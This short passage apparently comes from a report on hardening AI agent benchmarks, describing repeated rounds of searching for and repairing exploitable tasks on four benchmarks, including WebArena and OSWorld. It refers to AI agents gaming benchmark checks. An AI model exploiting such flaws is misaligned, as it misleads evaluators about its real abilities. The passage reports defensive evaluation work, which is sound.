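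The researchers repeated the cycle of search and repair three times on the four better-designed benchmarks. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. But a score found by search is only a lower limit on the attainable maximum, so a stronger model or a longer search might find exploits even where this one found none.
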